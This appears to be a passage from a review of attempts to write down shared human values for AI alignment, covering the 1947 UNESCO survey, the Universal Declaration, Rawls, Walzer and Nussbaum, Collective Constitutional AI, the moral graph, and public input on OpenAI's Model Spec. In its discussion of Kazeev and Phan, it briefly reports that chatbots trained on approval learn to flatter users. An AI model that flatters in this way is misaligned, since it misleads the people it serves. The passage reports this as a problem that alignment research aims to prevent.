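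Other researchers use something closer to shared components with personal weights. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) takes a common set of values from existing theories, including Schwartz's, and uses a person's or group's writing to estimate how strongly they hold each one. A language model then uses this profile to predict answers to opinion surveys. In one of the better results, profiles raised a model's accuracy from 44.5% to 57.4% for the attribute of religion. The components come from the theories rather than from people's choices, so this doesn't show that they are the ones people share.

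The intensities are also hard to measure. Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having the models rank texts against one another reduced this to 29%. The researchers scale each value separately, so a person who scores 5 for both tradition and freedom does not necessarily give them equal priority. These profiles can help predict what people will say, but they don't yet include the weights *w*ᵢₖ, which would show how people trade one value against another.

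## What written statements of shared values capture and leave out

Committees, governments and AI companies have tried to put shared human values into words. Each text's contents depend on whom its writers asked and how they handled disagreement.

### The UNESCO enquiry of 1947

In 1946 the United Nations created a Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, to draft an international bill of rights. UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, wanted to establish the philosophical principles behind it. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) describes how the agency sent 150 to 170 questionnaires to prominent people and institutions in March and April 1947, with a list of rights to consider. About sixty replied, including Mahatma Gandhi, the philosopher Benedetto Croce and the composer Arnold Schoenberg. A committee of eight assessed the replies in Paris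 and sent the Commission a report of its conclusions. Most of the Commission's members had never heard of the survey, and the Commission voted 8 to 4 against circulating the report or using it in drafting the bill.

Historians rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, when Asian politicians and postcolonial critics were attacking human rights as a Western idea. Some scholars took it as proof that the principles of human rights exist in every culture. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, finds that conclusion implausible. UNESCO published 30 replies in 1949, and Goodale found another 22 in the archives, along with several refusals that gave reasons. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to answer because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over.

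Even unanimous replies would not have shown that the principles were universal, because UNESCO chose whom to ask, gave them a list to react to, and heard back from fewer than half. Two members of the committee, Harold Laski and Lo Chung-Shu, had answered the survey they were assessing. Lo's reply set out a Confucian approach to human rights, which is good evidence that a Confucian can find reasons to support them, but much weaker evidence of what most people in China valued.

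### The anthropologists' objection

The American Anthropological Association published its "Statement on Human Rights" the same year. Goodale discovered that it grew out of the anthropologist Melville Herskovits's reply to UNESCO's survey. The statement argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must also respect cultural differences. It added that science had found no way to rank cultures and that standards are relative to the culture they come from. It concluded that a declaration based on the values of Western Europe and America would not apply to humanity as a whole.

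This is a fair warning to anyone drafting a universal text. The Universal Declaration, for example, includes a right to periodic holidays with pay, which means little to a farmer who works for himself. But the statement's demand that everyone respect other cultures is also a universal standard, and it would have no force in a culture that despised its neighbours. Respect for a culture can also conflict with respect for its members. If a woman wants to leave a marriage her family arranged, an outsider who defers to "her culture" sides with her family. In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration supporting human rights.

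### The Universal Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Forty-eight states voted for it and none against, while six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. Governments cast these votes, and most colonized peoples had no government of their own.

Some of the 30 articles in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are quite definite, such as the bans on slavery and torture. Others need interpretation. Article 29 lets the law limit people's rights to meet the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society, and governments disagree about what those requirements are. The Declaration also doesn't rank the rights, even when they conflict. If a newspaper reveals a politician's illness, for example, Article 19 protects the newspaper's freedom of expression and Article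 12 protects the politician's privacy.

The Declaration does not say whether rights come from God, nature or human agreement, which made it easier to agree on. In his introduction to UNESCO's 1949 volume, the philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

### Three accounts of what such texts achieve

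In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He thought such agreement could be more than a truce. Suppose two churches of equal size tolerate each other, and then one grows to include 90% of the population. It may start persecuting the other if it was tolerant only because it could not win a fight, but if its own teaching supports tolerance, its growth gives it no reason to stop tolerating the other.

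Readers can't tell from a signed text which kind of agreement lies behind it. The agreement may also depend on the facts. Ines and Tom would both oppose the death penalty if executions prevented no murders, but they would disagree if each execution prevented five. Rawls also limited his consensus to "reasonable" views, whose holders accept fair terms of cooperation with others, so his consensus leaves out some people whom a description of humanity would have to include.

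Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew at once what the signs meant and could imagine joining the march, though he would probably have disagreed with many of the marchers about how a just country should pay for health care. He called the detailed morality of a particular society "thick" and the part that strangers recognize "thin". In his view, people learn a thick morality from the start rather than building it up from a thin one, and the thin one becomes visible mainly in a crisis, when they face tyranny or massacre.

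If Walzer is right, a universal text will be better at condemning abuses than at designing institutions. It also can't replace the moralities people drew it from, because the marchers' "justice" gets most of its content from Czech life and history.

Martha Nussbaum wanted a text that could guide governments as well as condemn them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she listed ten central capabilities, or real opportunities to do or be something:

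- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

Because the list concerns opportunities, people who reject a way of life can still accept that others should be free to choose it. A monk who has given up sex and most kinds of play can support the whole list. But a sect that thinks its members shouldn't be free to leave can't, so whether the list could win an overlapping consensus, as Nussbaum hopes, also depends on whose views count.

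Nussbaum held that a government must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each capability on her list, and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. If a poor country can afford clinics or schools but not both, either choice leaves someone below a minimum, and the list doesn't determine which is worse. She left each country to decide what the minimum levels require in practice, and she expected the list to change.

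### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The Universal Declaration later became a source for the constitution of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. A constitution here is a list of principles for comparing a model's possible responses, and developers use these comparisons in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such principles more easily than the individual choices of paid raters.

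Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried writing a constitution for a chatbot with the public in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part. They were representative in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and voted on one another's proposals. Moderators cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements.

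A computer program sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of approval:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

They accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 86% approval in both groups would score 0.74 and be accepted. If group A were twice as large as group B, a statement with 95% approval in A and 60% in B would score only 0.57 and be rejected, even though 83% of all participants would have approved of it.

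This scoring is stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It protects a smaller group as long as the program identifies it as a group. If a 10% minority spread evenly across both groups unanimously opposed a statement and everyone else approved, the statement would still score 0.81. If the program placed the same people in a third group, their opposition would reduce the score to zero.

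Participants mostly agreed. On a typical statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" differed by about 75 percentage points. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions tested and did about equally well in mathematics and language. But its answers to opinion questions were slightly less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because principles about impartiality made it decline to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are, so rules for its behaviour are an imperfect guide to their own values.

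Anthropic announced in March 2024 that it had added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to Claude's constitution. Huang and colleagues had not asked participants how to resolve conflicts between principles, so the model had to make those trade-offs itself.

### The moral graph

Critics thought many of the public's principles, such as that the AI should always do the right thing, were too vague to be useful. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find out what people pay attention to when they act on a value. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl wants advice about an abortion, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters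 carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant and wrote a "values card" listing what the participant would look for in a good answer. One card on the abortion question was about whether the girl could make her own choice without anyone imposing an agenda on her, and another was about finding more experienced people in her life who could help her gain perspective. Participants then read short stories, also by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They ranked the values with PageRank, a web search method in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value.

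The result had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small circle. About 89% of participants thought it was fair, even if their own value had not come out on top. The lack of other circles is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because at least 97% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values had no arrow. Connecting all 85 values takes at least 84 arrows, and a network that connects them with exactly 84 can't contain a circle, so 100 arrows leave little room for one.

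The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. They could test this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person makes the opposite change.

The interviews turned slogans such as "Abortion is murder" into more personal concerns, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. But a participant who believes abortion is murder could agree that the girl should talk to someone older and still want abortion banned. The graph shows considerable agreement about how to advise her but does not settle the dispute about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues also left out conflicts they could not resolve, which they say arose about 4% of the time.

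### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom were in the United States. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the Spec itself. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec.

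Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have scored 50%. The average doesn't show whether the disagreement was spread evenly among participants or came mostly from a minority of them.

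The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. Developers had already trained that model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it matched participants. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and notes that participants judged responses without weighing one principle against another.

OpenAI decided how much the public could influence the Spec. It adopted some of the changes its researchers drew from the answers, postponed others, and rejected others because of its principles or practical difficulties. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Its staff considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation, and the company was less willing to change its highest-level rules.

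### No single set, or a fixed floor

All three exercises produced one set of rules or values for a whole population. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that no single set applies to all individuals or cultures, and that values change over time. In their example, which resembles the tannery dispute, the defender and the opponent of a polluting factory both appeal to the good of the community. Tzeng and Dignum want AI systems to represent the different parties and help them negotiate. They still recommend Schwartz's theory as a starting point, so their claim is easier to defend if it means that people differ in how they prioritize and apply values, rather than that they share none.

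Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that there is no single "humanity" to align AI with, but they don't want AI to reproduce every value that people hold. For instance, people reward chatbots for agreeing with them, so chatbots trained on approval learn to flatter. As a fixed minimum, Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI system should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that minimum, it can adapt to different cultures and priorities.

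They would therefore allow a system to present several reasonable answers or adopt a viewpoint the user selects, as long as it respects the floor. They are more critical of letting human opinion determine the answers' content. If 30% of a population held a false belief about vaccines, a system that matched the distribution of opinion would repeat the falsehood 30% of the time.

The floor excludes some very common values. Kazeev and Phan don't want AI to help with nepotistic hiring, even where people consider it normal, although nepotism is on Antweiler's list of human universals. They defend the floor as what people would want from AI after reflection, and point out that users say they value honesty. But some people might reflect and still reject the floor. A dying man might decide he would rather hear a comforting lie, which a system with this floor could not tell him. The system could still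 choose what to emphasize and when, so the floor would not settle the two sisters' disagreement about whether to raise the subject at all.

Lawfulness is harder to treat as neutral. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that rules should be predictable and apply without favouritism, which researchers can measure without judging the rules' content. But a law that barred all women from a profession could meet that standard. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, but deciding which laws are unjust requires some of the contested values that the floor was supposed to avoid.

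Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, reject both paternalism and the view that a system should satisfy any preference, appropriate or not. They propose that individuals and communities decide what kind of flourishing an AI should support, with oversight from many institutions instead of one. But a community may choose aims that some of its members want to escape, a difficulty the anthropologists also faced in 1947.

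In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system could do exactly what its developer and users want and still harm people who have no say in it. LaCroix therefore treats value conflicts as a continuing governance problem, in which the people affected need ways to challenge decisions. This approach doesn't require a complete description of human values, but someone still has to decide who counts as affected and when a system is aligned enough.

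### How the texts compare

| Text | Does it state priorities? | Does it cover partiality to one's own? | Does it say how to apply a value? | Does it allow for change? | Does it represent dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | No ranking of rights | Partly: it protects the family and parents' choice of education | Clearly for slavery and torture, vaguely elsewhere | No procedure for amendment | No, though the record of the vote shows abstentions |
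| Nussbaum's capabilities | A minimum for each, but no ranking | Partly: it protects attachments to others | Each country decides | Yes | Partly: people may decline to use a capability |
| Public constitution (2023) | No | It stresses impartiality | Mostly in general terms | Only if someone repeats the exercise | Only in the separate voting data |
| Moral graph (2024) | Partly: some values are "wiser" in a given context | Not a topic of the exercise | Yes, for three questions | New participants can add values | It omits unresolved conflicts |
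| OpenAI's Model Spec | It ranks levels of rules | Not a topic of the public survey | Partly: many rules need interpretation | Yes | One set of defaults, with some personalization |
| Kazeev and Phan's floor | Yes: competence within three limits | It rules out nepotism | Partly: it proposes outside tests | Enforcement can become stricter | Only above the floor |

Partiality is the largest gap. The Declaration protects families, but it does not say how much a parent may do for one child at the expense of others. A chatbot faces the same problem if two applicants for the same job each ask it to improve their application letters, since their aims conflict, as the two mothers' did. A rule to be "as helpful as possible" doesn't say whether the chatbot should also consider which applicant deserves the job.

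The texts handle change better. OpenAI has revised its Spec several times since 2024, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it an evolving document. The Declaration's wording has stayed the same, but states have added to it and departed from it in later treaties. The two main human rights covenants of 1966, for example, include a right of peoples to self-determination and leave out the Declaration's right to own property.

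Dissent usually appears only outside the text, in abstentions, refusals and tables of votes. Huang and colleagues considered weighting principles in training by their level of support, but decided against it. They trained the model on the principles alone and published the voting data separately, so anyone can look up how many participants rejected a principle.
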